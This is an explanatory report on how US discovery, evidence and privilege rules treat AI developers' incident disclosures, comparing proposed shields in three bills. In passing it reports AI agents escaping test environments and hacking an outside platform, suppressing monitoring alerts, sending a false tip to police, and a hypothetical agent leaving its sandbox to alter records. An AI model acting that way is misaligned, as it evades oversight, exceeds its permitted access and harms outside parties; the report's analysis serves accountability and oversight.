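# Liability exposure and legal protection for voluntary AI incident disclosures

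## How an incident report can be used against the company that wrote it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A voluntary disclosure is a developer's report of either one that no law required. Other developers can use the report to avoid the same failure, and governments can use it to see which failures recur. People with a claim against the developer can use it too, because it is a written account of what went wrong from the party that holds the logs. Lawmakers, lawyers and safety researchers disagree about how the law should treat these reports. Some want to shield them by limiting who may see them or how they may be used. Others would leave them open to the courts, like any other company document. A third group would require developers to report instead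 of relying on voluntary disclosure.

In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and write after-action reports. Hoefer adds that such a report, if candid, could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

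Thirteen days after that article appeared, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its published reports as a sign of good faith. The claims are still only allegations. The case is in state court, where state rules apply, but many states have modelled their rules on the federal ones, which are the usual place to start.

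### From the engineer's notes to the courtroom

The written record of an incident begins before any report, with an alert, a ticket, or a chat thread in which engineers work out what the agent did. Once the company has reason to expect a lawsuit, it must keep that material. This duty comes from judge-made law, as the Federal Judicial Center notes in *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure only sets the penalties for losing electronic records that a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep and that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule does not penalise a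 company for never having created a record.

Once a lawsuit begins, each side can use discovery to force the other to hand over relevant documents. Under Rule 26(b)(1), which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible as evidence. The plaintiff can ask for the tickets and the chat thread as well as the polished report, and can question the people who wrote them under oath. A published report makes this easier because the plaintiff knows which dates and systems to ask about. Government lawyers can demand information before they sue. California Attorney General Bonta's office served subpoenas on OpenAI before it sued, and in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil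 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* Bonta alleges that the company answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

A discoverable document can still be inadmissible, meaning that a court may not consider it as evidence. Rule 401 of the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) defines relevance broadly, as any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless another rule or statute excludes it. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but the harm a report does to the company by being accurate is not unfair prejudice.

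Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay (an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of its contents) when its opponent offers it, so a company cannot use a hearsay objection to keep out its own incident report. For a company, the rule covers what its authorised spokespeople publish and what any employee said, while still employed, about a matter within the job. The treatise section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who apologises after a crash and confesses to drinking. Many older decisions excluded such a remark from the case against the trucking company because the driver had no authority to speak for it, but the federal rule admits it. The employee need not even have first-hand knowledge, according to LexPlug's *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc*, which covers a 1978 appeal about a wolf that a wildlife centre's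 director of education kept at home. An engineer's message guessing at the cause of an incident can therefore also be used against the developer.

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a plaintiff can put the developer's report before the jury, but the developer cannot use the rule to offer the same report as proof of how careful it was. To prove that, it would have to call witnesses or show that the report meets the conditions for routine business records in Rule 803(6). But if the plaintiff reads out one part of the report, Rule 106 lets the developer insist on any other part that the jury ought in fairness to hear.

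### What a report can prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed by an AI system may be unable to prove, or even recognise, that a system was responsible, and that disclosures can help them trace the connection. An incident report may state at the outset that the system caused the harm.

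An incident report can also show that the company knew about a danger, which makes it hard to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, listed what else a company's safety records can reveal: whether the company thought the hazard was dangerous, whether it assigned someone to fix it, what that person did, and whether the company usually let hazards persist. The same records matter for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant and which often require proof of malice. The court gave the example of a Ford memorandum on the costs of a safety feature, which exposed the carmaker to enormous punitive damages in a 1981 case.

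Bonta's complaint shows how a plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it. It cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that the company could foresee one. It also repeats OpenAI's disclosure to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That answers a suspicion that OpenAI hid what it knew, but Bonta presents it as proof of "alarming gaps" in monitoring.

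A report can also be used in a lawsuit over a later incident. Rule 404(b) forbids using earlier wrongs to argue that a defendant acted in character, but allows using them to prove knowledge. The treatise section *Rationale* gives the standard example of a prior accident, which is admissible to show notice of a defect. A near miss that harmed nobody and gave nobody grounds to sue may therefore become evidence if a similar failure later causes harm.

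### The defences a company already has

A privilege is a rule that lets a party withhold a communication from discovery. The most secure is the attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer who told the company's lawyer about a broken alarm must still answer when the plaintiff asks whether the alarm was broken.

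Work-product protection, under Rule 26(b)(3), covers documents that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation. The other side can still obtain them by showing that it has a substantial need for them and can't get their equivalent without undue hardship, but the judge must protect the lawyer's opinions and theories. If a developer writes an after-action report to prevent a repeat, or because federal guidance calls for one, rather than for litigation, a court may treat it as an ordinary business record. This gives companies a motive to put lawyers in charge, as many do after data breaches. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, warns that a company's written record of harms may be open to discovery and advises companies to have in-house counsel translate incidents into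 engineering requirements. Lawyers' notes may also be harder to admit as evidence against the company. Hunton's *Outside Counsel Statements and the Party Exception to Hearsay* describes a split among courts and cites one that refused to treat a lawyer's notes of employee interviews as the client's own statement.

Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to the government waives the privilege toward everyone, including private plaintiffs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), the waiver extends to undisclosed documents on the same subject only if the company waived intentionally and fairness requires the court to consider the documents together. The rule does not restore privilege for the document the company handed over. Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order that a disclosure connected with a case before it does not waive privilege in that court or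 any other. But a developer that volunteers a report to an agency usually has no pending case in which to request such an order.

When a company takes measures after an accident that would have made the accident less likely, Rule 407 bars the plaintiff from using them to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning, so that companies are not discouraged from improving safety. The measures need not be physical. The cases in *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* include a fence beside a creek, a changed warning label and a memorandum telling railway staff to enforce a policy. But the plaintiff may still use the repair to contradict a witness or, if the company disputes the point, to show that a precaution was feasible. The committee notes in the *2010 US Code* (2010) explain that the rule does not cover measures taken before the harmful event. The rule does not define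 "measures", and courts have interpreted the word differently. An investigation that finds a cause is not itself a repair, so a company has weak grounds under this wording for excluding the findings along with the repair. In Texas, *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect.

The self-critical analysis privilege is the defence closest to incident reporting, and the least dependable. It dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a ruling by the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The plaintiff in a malpractice suit wanted the minutes of any hospital committee that had discussed Frank Bredice's death. The judge refused. He reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another's work usefully if their suggestions could be used as denunciations in court, and that opening the meetings to discovery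 would put an end to them. The privilege was qualified, so a showing of exceptional necessity could defeat it. The judge had heard legal argument and one doctor's testimony, but the opinion contains no data on what hospitals did when courts ordered disclosure.

Twenty-two years later, in Dowling, the Ninth Circuit declined to extend the idea to routine safety reviews. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on deck, and he blamed oil from leaking equipment. The shipping company withheld its safety committee's minutes, apart from heavily redacted excerpts, and won at trial. The appeals court ordered it to produce the minutes and granted a new trial. The judges thought companies would keep reviewing safety anyway, to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, and pointed out that carmakers had continued to do so after the Ford case. That too was a prediction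 about behaviour, based on one industry. The judges also saw nothing unfair in using a document that a company had chosen to write, though they thought it might be unfair to make a company hand over a self-critical assessment that the government had required. By that reasoning, a voluntary disclosure has a weaker claim to protection than a compulsory one.

The Ninth Circuit left room for the privilege to protect investigations into accidents that have already happened. It said that fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle those investigations, and it did not disagree with a 1987 decision that had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. An AI developer's analysis of an incident is this kind of investigation, but a document qualifies only if the company expected it to be confidential when writing it and kept it confidential. Publishing the report breaks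 that condition, and sending it to an agency may break it as well. The opinion also mentions an earlier ruling that the privilege fails when a government agency seeks the documents. Companies do sometimes win. Foley's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes Tice v. American Airlines, in which a district court protected consultants' safety reports, though the plaintiffs were alleging age discrimination rather than suing over an accident.

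### One invented report, sentence by sentence

Suppose that an AI developer volunteers this report to a federal agency, with no shield in force:

> On 3 May an agent under test left its sandbox and altered an outside company's records. Our engineers had flagged the open network route on 10 April. We found the event on 20 June. We have since closed the route.

A sandbox is an isolated test environment. The outside company sues for negligence in federal court and requests the report in discovery. It gets all four sentences because none is a confidential exchange with a lawyer. Under Rule 801(d)(2), none can be excluded as hearsay.

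The sentence about 3 May gives the plaintiff the event, the date and the cause. Without it, the outside company might have known only that its records were wrong. The developer can still dispute the amount of harm and deny negligence, since a sandbox may fail despite reasonable care, but it has no good argument for keeping the sentence from the jury. Even if a lawyer had drafted the sentence, the plaintiff could have got the same facts by questioning the engineers.

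The mention of 10 April is the most dangerous part of the report. It shows that the developer knew of the open route 23 days before the agent got out. That bears on foreseeability and, if managers read the warning and went ahead anyway, on punitive damages. It also leads the plaintiff to the original ticket. Rule 407 does not cover a warning that came before the incident, and a court that followed Dowling would order the developer to produce the ticket, much as the shipping company had to produce minutes that mentioned a leak. The developer could still offer context, for example that the engineers rated the route a low risk or flagged two hundred other things that week, and Rule 106 would help it get the rest of the ticket in front of the jury.

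To be thorough, the developer might also have attached to the report a lawyer's memo of 12 April on the company's liability if the route stayed open. Privilege would have kept the memo from the plaintiff, but giving it to the agency probably waived that protection. The plaintiff may also get the lawyer's other memos about the route if the court finds that the waiver was intentional and that fairness requires their disclosure.

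The date of 20 June shows that the agent's changes went unnoticed for 48 days. A plaintiff would argue that the monitoring was poor and that damage from those weeks was avoidable. Anthropic faced similar criticism in October 2026, after one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. By Hoefer's account, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police objected to the delay of roughly two months. The date also helps the invented developer somewhat, because a company that knew nothing until 20 June was not hiding anything in May. A court that accepted the self-critical analysis privilege might protect the developer's opinions about why its monitoring failed, but courts have not usually extended the privilege to objective facts such as a date. By 20 June the developer also has reason to expect a lawsuit, so it risks penalties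 under Rule 37(e) if it lets an automatic process delete the May logs in July.

The closed route is the only point on which a rule clearly favors the developer. Rule 407 stops the plaintiff from using the repair to prove earlier negligence. But if the developer's witness testifies that closing the route sooner would have made testing impossible, feasibility is in dispute and the jury may hear about the repair on that point. It is less clear that the rule applies if an engineer closed the route on 1 June, during ordinary maintenance, before anyone had found the incident, though some courts still apply it. *Rationale* quotes a 2010 Arizona decision, which reasoned that a company that makes improvements without knowing of an accident may still fear claimants it has not yet heard from.

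### Kinds of shield, from weakest to strongest

Existing law would probably let the plaintiff's lawyers obtain all four of those sentences but keep one of them from the jury. A legislature that wanted a different result could choose from several kinds of legal protection, listed here in rough order of strength.

1. Confidentiality. Those who receive the report may not pass it on. Judges can already order this in a lawsuit, under Rule 26(c), for trade secrets and other sensitive commercial information. The outside company's lawyers would still read the report and use it at trial.
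2. A public-records exemption. The agency may refuse to release the report to people who request government records. A journalist, or a victim who does not yet know what happened, loses one way of finding out. A plaintiff who has already sued can ask the developer instead.
3. No waiver of privilege. The developer can give the agency its lawyer's memo of 12 April and still withhold it from the plaintiff. The report itself, which was never privileged, gains nothing.
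4. A bar on evidence. The plaintiff may read the report but may not put it before the jury. Rule 407 does this for repairs. In the example, the plaintiff's lawyers would use the report to find the ticket of 10 April and then offer the ticket.
5. A bar on discovery. The plaintiff cannot obtain the report from the developer at all. The District of Columbia has a statute of this kind for hospital review committees, partly in order to write the Bredice ruling into law. As *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center* quotes it, the statute bars both discovery and admission of the committees' minutes and findings, absent "extraordinary necessity", but does not cover primary health records. For an AI developer, the nearest thing to those records would be the logs and the tickets.
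6. A limit on regulators' use. Agencies may read the report and learn from it but may not base a penalty on it. They remain free to act on evidence that they find elsewhere.
7. Immunity for the conduct. The law removes or reduces liability or punishment for the incident itself. Within the scope of the immunity, the ticket, the logs and the engineers' testimony cease to matter too.

The order is only rough, because the protections work against different people. A limit on regulators' use does not stop the outside company's lawsuit, and a bar on discovery in private suits may not block an attorney general's subpoena. A statute can combine several protections. A use restriction bars the use of a report against the reporter but leaves the reporter liable on other evidence. A bar on evidence and a limit on regulators' use are both use restrictions. Civil procedure already has a small one in Rule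 36(b), under which a fact that a party admits in answer to a formal request binds it in that case, but its opponents may not use the admission in any other. A safe harbor protects a company only if it meets stated conditions, such as reporting promptly and in good faith. In 2024 the NTIA left open whether disclosing incidents should give AI companies this protection, and noted that some commenters doubted whether companies should have a safe harbor for harms connected with their systems.

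Courts are unlikely to create the stronger protections. Rule 501 lets federal judges develop privileges case by case, but the Supreme Court has said it is disinclined to use that power expansively. A new court rule that creates a privilege takes effect only if Congress approves it. State law also governs privilege in federal court when the claim arises under state law, as a negligence claim usually does, so a federal protection would be of little use unless it expressly overrode state law. Proposals to protect AI incident reports, including the AI Incident Reporting Act, have therefore gone to Congress.

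## The case for shielding AI incident reports, and the bills that would do it

If a developer explains how an agent got out of its sandbox, every other developer that runs similar tests can look for the same hole, but only the developer that wrote the report bears the legal risk. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they expect companies to supply too little of it. People who favour a shield conclude that the law should reduce the risk for developers that report candidly.

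In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument. They proposed that developers of the most advanced models report incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, one another and outside experts. They expected developers to be deterred by the loss of commercial secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the worry that competitors would stay out and escape the same exposure. They warned that disclosure could increase a developer's legal exposure, and that a duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously. They therefore proposed a safe harbor, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, against "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework".

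Kolt and nine co-authors named no developer that had kept quiet for fear of a lawsuit, so in 2024 the idea that this fear discourages reporting was a plausible guess. Three of the ten, including Kolt, had worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would do the reporting. Their wording also leaves open an important question: if a victim learns from a report what happened and sues, does the liability arise from participation or from the incident? Immunity would end that lawsuit, while a use restriction would only keep the report out of it.

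Other parts of the plan do not involve the courts and address problems that a shield against lawsuits would do little to solve. To deal with free-riding, only developers that contributed reports would receive other developers' reports. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. Reports could go to other companies without the name of the developer that submitted them, to protect its reputation.

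*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends pilot safe harbors to encourage candid and early reporting. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published the brief in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Most of the brief's six other recommendations would add to developers' duties. They include compulsory reports of near misses, independent investigations of the most serious events, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The safe harbor would soften this stricter regime, though the call for a pilot suggests that its effect is still unproven.

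The rules on preserving data matter to potential plaintiffs. A plaintiff who cannot use the report can still learn what happened from the logs, though less conveniently. But if the developer has deleted the logs, the report may be the only good record.

Damages complicate the public-good argument. If a report would save other developers $30 million but expose its author to a $10 million judgment, society as a whole would gain from it, yet the author has good reason not to write it. But the $10 million would compensate someone the agent harmed, and a shield that wiped out the judgment would leave that person with the loss. Supporters of shields can answer that victims lose nothing when the law hides a report that nobody would otherwise have written, as long as they can still sue on other evidence. Whether they could do so in practice depends on the shield's wording.

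### What Moran's bill protects

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It contains every kind of shield described earlier except immunity for the conduct itself. The text is dated 23 June 2026 and leaves the bill number and committee blank.

The reports the bill would protect are compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a listed event had occurred. The list includes a model trying to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and capabilities that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with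 chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Near misses would count only if they would have posed a serious risk and luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offence.

Kolt and colleagues worried that developers would not take part, but Moran's bill requires a designated developer and its designated competitors to report. The shield therefore has a narrower purpose, which is to make compulsory reports candid rather than a few guarded lines approved by a lawyer. It covers only material submitted under the bill, so a developer that Commerce has not designated, or one that wants to report something outside the list, would apparently get no protection for volunteering.

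The protections are in section 2(d). Paragraph (2) exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law under which anyone can request government records, and from similar state and local laws. Paragraph (1) adds some confidentiality by having Commerce write procedures against unauthorised disclosure of sensitive, classified or security-relevant information.

Under paragraph (3), giving information to Commerce does not waive any privilege. Without such a clause, a careful company would leave its lawyer's analysis out of the report, so the main benefit is that Commerce gets more complete reports.

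Paragraph (4)(A) matters most in private lawsuits. It bars the report from evidence, discovery and any other use in civil, criminal or administrative cases against the developer that submitted it. It also protects communications and materials that the developer created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. An engineer's draft for Commerce qualifies, but a root-cause analysis that the engineering team also used to repair the sandbox probably does not, because it had two purposes.

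The clause applies to cases against the developer, so if a victim sued someone else, such as the cloud company that hosted the agent, it would not clearly stop the victim from demanding the developer's report for use in that case. The clause also has no exception for a developer that wants to rely on its own report. OpenAI has cited its published reports as a sign of good faith, but under the bill as written, a developer could not show a jury its filing with Commerce for that purpose.

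Paragraph (4)(B) bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action against it. The ban on enforcement is easy to understand, since a company will be guarded with an agency that can fine it for what it admits. The ban on using the information "to regulate" is harder to reconcile with the case for reporting, because Kolt and colleagues intended their framework partly to give policymakers the facts they need to write better rules. If a developer's reports showed that one sandbox design kept failing, Commerce might be unable to rely on them for a sandbox rule that bound that developer.

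Paragraph (4)(C) then makes three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could warn the operators of a vulnerable system, for example.
- Commerce may use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- The restrictions do not affect anyone's liability for the underlying incident where a claimant can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report".

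The exception for independent information keeps this bill from granting immunity. The developer remains liable for everything it did, but the report can't be used as proof. The bill does not define "independently", however. Private plaintiffs who have never seen the report should have little trouble showing that their evidence is independent. It is less clear whether a government investigator could do so, because paragraph (5) lets Commerce share reports with other federal agencies, including law enforcement, provided the same restrictions apply there.

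An investigator might know to demand engineers' tickets only because of the report, even though the tickets are older than it. Under Moran's bill, a court could read the words "otherwise used" as forbidding that demand, or read the exception as allowing it. The bill also assigns no burden of proof. Criminal law does so in a similar situation. When the government forces a witness to testify under a grant of immunity, the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Kastigar v. United States* requires prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source.

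The bill does less to spread the lessons than the public-good argument would suggest. Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about certain reports, within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. But the bill does not require Commerce to share the lessons with other developers or to publish even an anonymous summary. Commerce could choose to send warnings under the safety exception, but developers that would benefit from a candid report might still never hear of it.

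### Filing the invented report

In the invented report from earlier, an agent left its sandbox on 3 May and altered an outside company's records. Suppose now that Commerce has designated the developer and that the developer must report the event. The developer found the event on 20 June, so it has until 27 June to file, and it files the same four sentences.

When the outside company sues, it cannot obtain the report or quote from it at trial. It can still obtain most of the evidence the report was based on, but it has to find that evidence itself.

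To prove what happened on 3 May, the company can start with its own servers, which may show the altered records and the address the agent connected from. It can then demand the developer's logs for that day. The developer's systems made those logs automatically, weeks before anyone thought of a report, so the "sole purpose" clause does not cover them. The company's lawyers can question the developer's engineers under oath about what the agent did, but not about what they told Commerce. They can also formally ask the developer, under Rule 36, to admit that its agent altered the records. The developer must answer truthfully, regardless of what it has filed with the government.

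The warning of 10 April is harder to find. Without the report to point them to the ticket, the plaintiff's lawyers must guess that someone may have raised a concern, and ask for every document about network access from the sandbox in the months before the incident. That request covers the ticket, so the developer has to produce it, but a judge might narrow the request as disproportionate or the lawyers might word it badly. The plaintiff loses more if the engineer gave the warning only aloud, in a meeting. The report might then be the only written record of the warning, and without it the plaintiff would depend on what people remember under oath.

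If the developer had attached its lawyer's memo of 12 April, paragraph (3) would keep the memo from the plaintiff.

The chat thread in which engineers discovered the event would show the date of 20 June. Suppose it also shows that one engineer had noticed the altered records on 5 June and understood what they meant. The plaintiff can use the thread to argue that the developer was slow, but cannot use the report to accuse the developer of giving Commerce a false date. Commerce can, because the bill lets it use a report to enforce the reporting duty. If the engineer's knowledge counts as the developer's, the report was due on 12 June and came 15 days late. At up to $2 million a day, the developer could owe up to $30 million for the delay, even though nobody could use the report to fine it for the escape itself.

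The closed route changes least because Rule 407 already covers it. Where that rule lets the plaintiff mention the repair, the plaintiff can prove it with network settings and maintenance records instead of the report.

A plaintiff with good lawyers and enough money could rebuild most of a shielded report through discovery, and would mainly lose the force of a single plain admission in the company's own words. A plaintiff with less money would lose more, because discovery can cost more than a small claim is worth.

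The outside company can use its right to sue on independent evidence only if it knows whom to sue. Hugging Face did, but a company with weaker security might not. Moran's bill doesn't require the developer or Commerce to tell the victim, and its public-records exemption prevents the victim from finding out through a records request. Other laws may require notice in some cases, such as state statutes that apply when a breach exposes personal information.

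The independent-evidence exception also depends on the evidence surviving. A developer that expects a lawsuit must keep its records, but one that believes the victim knows nothing may persuade itself that no lawsuit is coming. The bill lets Commerce inspect records and write regulations, but it has no express rule on how long developers must keep their logs. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers preserve, which would make the exception more useful to victims.

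Moran's bill would have done little to block California's suit against OpenAI, because the company statements that Bonta cites were not reports to the Commerce Department. If a developer filed a protected report and then published a blog post on the same incident, the bill would protect only the report, which would give the developer's lawyers a new reason to advise against the post.

### The cyber statute behind the wording

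Moran's clauses closely resemble those of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). That law provides for mandatory reporting of serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by companies in sectors such as energy and banking. Like Moran's clauses, it exempts reports from public-records laws, preserves privilege, and keeps both the reports and materials created solely to prepare them out of evidence and discovery.

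CIRCIA is more explicit than Moran's bill about both its protections and their limits. Its bar on evidence names state courts and state regulators, while Moran's refers to "any" action or proceeding, which should include state courts but leaves more room for argument. CIRCIA also states that companies gain no defence against discovery of records they did not create solely for the report. Under Moran's bill, a plaintiff has to infer this from the "sole purpose" wording and the exception for independent information.

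Moran's bill gives reporting companies more protection from regulators. CIRCIA lets an agency use the reported information for regulation if the agency allows companies to meet its own reporting requirements by filing with CISA, and Moran's bill has no such exception. CIRCIA gives more protection to companies that report voluntarily, since it also covers reports that no rule required. It also bars lawsuits based solely on submitting a compulsory report, but not lawsuits over the hack itself.

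CIRCIA also shows how hard it can be to define a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that four years after Congress passed the act there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. The list of reportable events in Moran's bill determines both which reports are compulsory and which get the shield. One entry covers attempts to gain unauthorised access. It excludes behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that breaks out during a hacking test falls within that exclusion. A cautious developer would probably file anyway, to avoid the penalty and claim the protection.

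### Two bills that make different bargains

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the much larger *FRONTIER Act* (2026) a month after Moran's text. It would also compel reports but would protect them far less. A developer of a frontier model, which the bill defines by the computing power used to train it, would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Such incidents include loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

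To keep the reports confidential, Commerce would have to limit access to staff who need to know, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The bill's public-records exemption covers assessments by independent verification organisations, the licensed outside bodies that would check the largest developers' safety work. It does not mention incident reports, so Commerce would have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for confidential commercial information. The bill also gives the verifiers, but not developers, immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models the verifiers assessed. It does not bar developers' incident reports from discovery or use as evidence, limit how regulators can use them, or preserve privilege.

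Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside company in the example could still demand the four sentences from the developer and read them to a jury, as it can today. Its state attorney general might have had a copy since June. The bill would stop states from imposing their own frontier incident-reporting duties on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists California's SB 53 among its targets. But the bill would preserve state laws that apply to everyone, not just AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims would survive, as would probably much of a suit such as Bonta's.

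The bill does more than Moran's to share lessons from incidents. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents reviewed. The bill's cosponsors come from both parties and include Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which the House referred it on 23 July 2026. It also went to the science committee.

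A year earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had taken a different approach in the U.S. Senate. Her RISE Act, *S. 2081* (2025), offers AI developers immunity for some of the harm itself if they publish information about their products. It covers errors that an AI product makes when a learned professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model specification and a model card describing the product's training, testing and limits. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about known failure modes. Developers lose the immunity if they act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct.

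The duty most like incident reporting requires a developer that discovers a new and material failure mode to update its documents within 30 days. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes harm after that date, it loses the immunity for its product.

If a developer learns on 1 March that its diagnostic tool misreads images from one make of scanner, it has until 31 March to disclose the flaw. If it says nothing and a doctor, unaware of the flaw, misses a tumour on 15 April, the patient can argue that the silence caused the harm and that the developer has no immunity. If the doctor had missed the tumour on 20 March, the developer would keep its immunity unless its conduct was reckless or worse, even though it already knew of the flaw. The 30 days give the developer time to check whether a suspected fault is real, but patients bear the risk in the meantime.

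The RISE Act would not help the developer in the sandbox example, because the agent was being tested, no professional was using it for a client, and the victim was an outside company. A published failure mode is also less than a full incident report. A developer can disclose that a tool misreads certain scans without saying whom it harmed, when the developer found out or who ignored a warning. But for known faults in products on the market, the bill has an advantage over Moran's because the people at risk can read the disclosure. Lummis introduced the RISE Act on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

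| Kind of shield | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes, for sensitive information | Yes, but state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports | No, publication is the price of protection |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Not for incident reports | No |
| No waiver of privilege | Yes | No | No |
| Bar on evidence | Yes | No | No |
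| Bar on discovery | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on regulators' use | Yes | No | No |
| Immunity for the conduct | No | Only for outside verifiers | Yes, for errors in professional use |

### What the White House can promise

The executive branch can act faster than Congress, and in the autumn of 2026 it changed its tone within about five weeks. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It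 put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to the government.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 12 November the task force discussed ways to encourage critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a newsletter from later that month in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the resulting advice. The task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date now that AI has made attacks more dangerous.

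This advice probably does not help an AI developer whose own model misbehaves. The newsletter describes the advice as benefiting companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, and in the July incident that description fits Hugging Face much better than OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, also separates the two subjects of the November meeting. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, while the talk of legal protection concerned infrastructure providers such as banks and energy firms. A developer that lost its model weights to a hacker might qualify as a victim, but one whose agent hacked somebody else has a much weaker claim. So the November advice did not clearly withdraw the October warning to developers.

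Even read generously, the White House task force's advice would protect a company only from federal regulators. A federal agency can usually choose not to bring a case, but that choice doesn't change the law. A private plaintiff who sues for negligence relies on state-law rights, which a federal agency cannot waive. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws and answer to their own voters. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, four days after the task force met. Congress could override state law by statute, as Moran's bill would do for the use of reports, but the task force's advice cannot.

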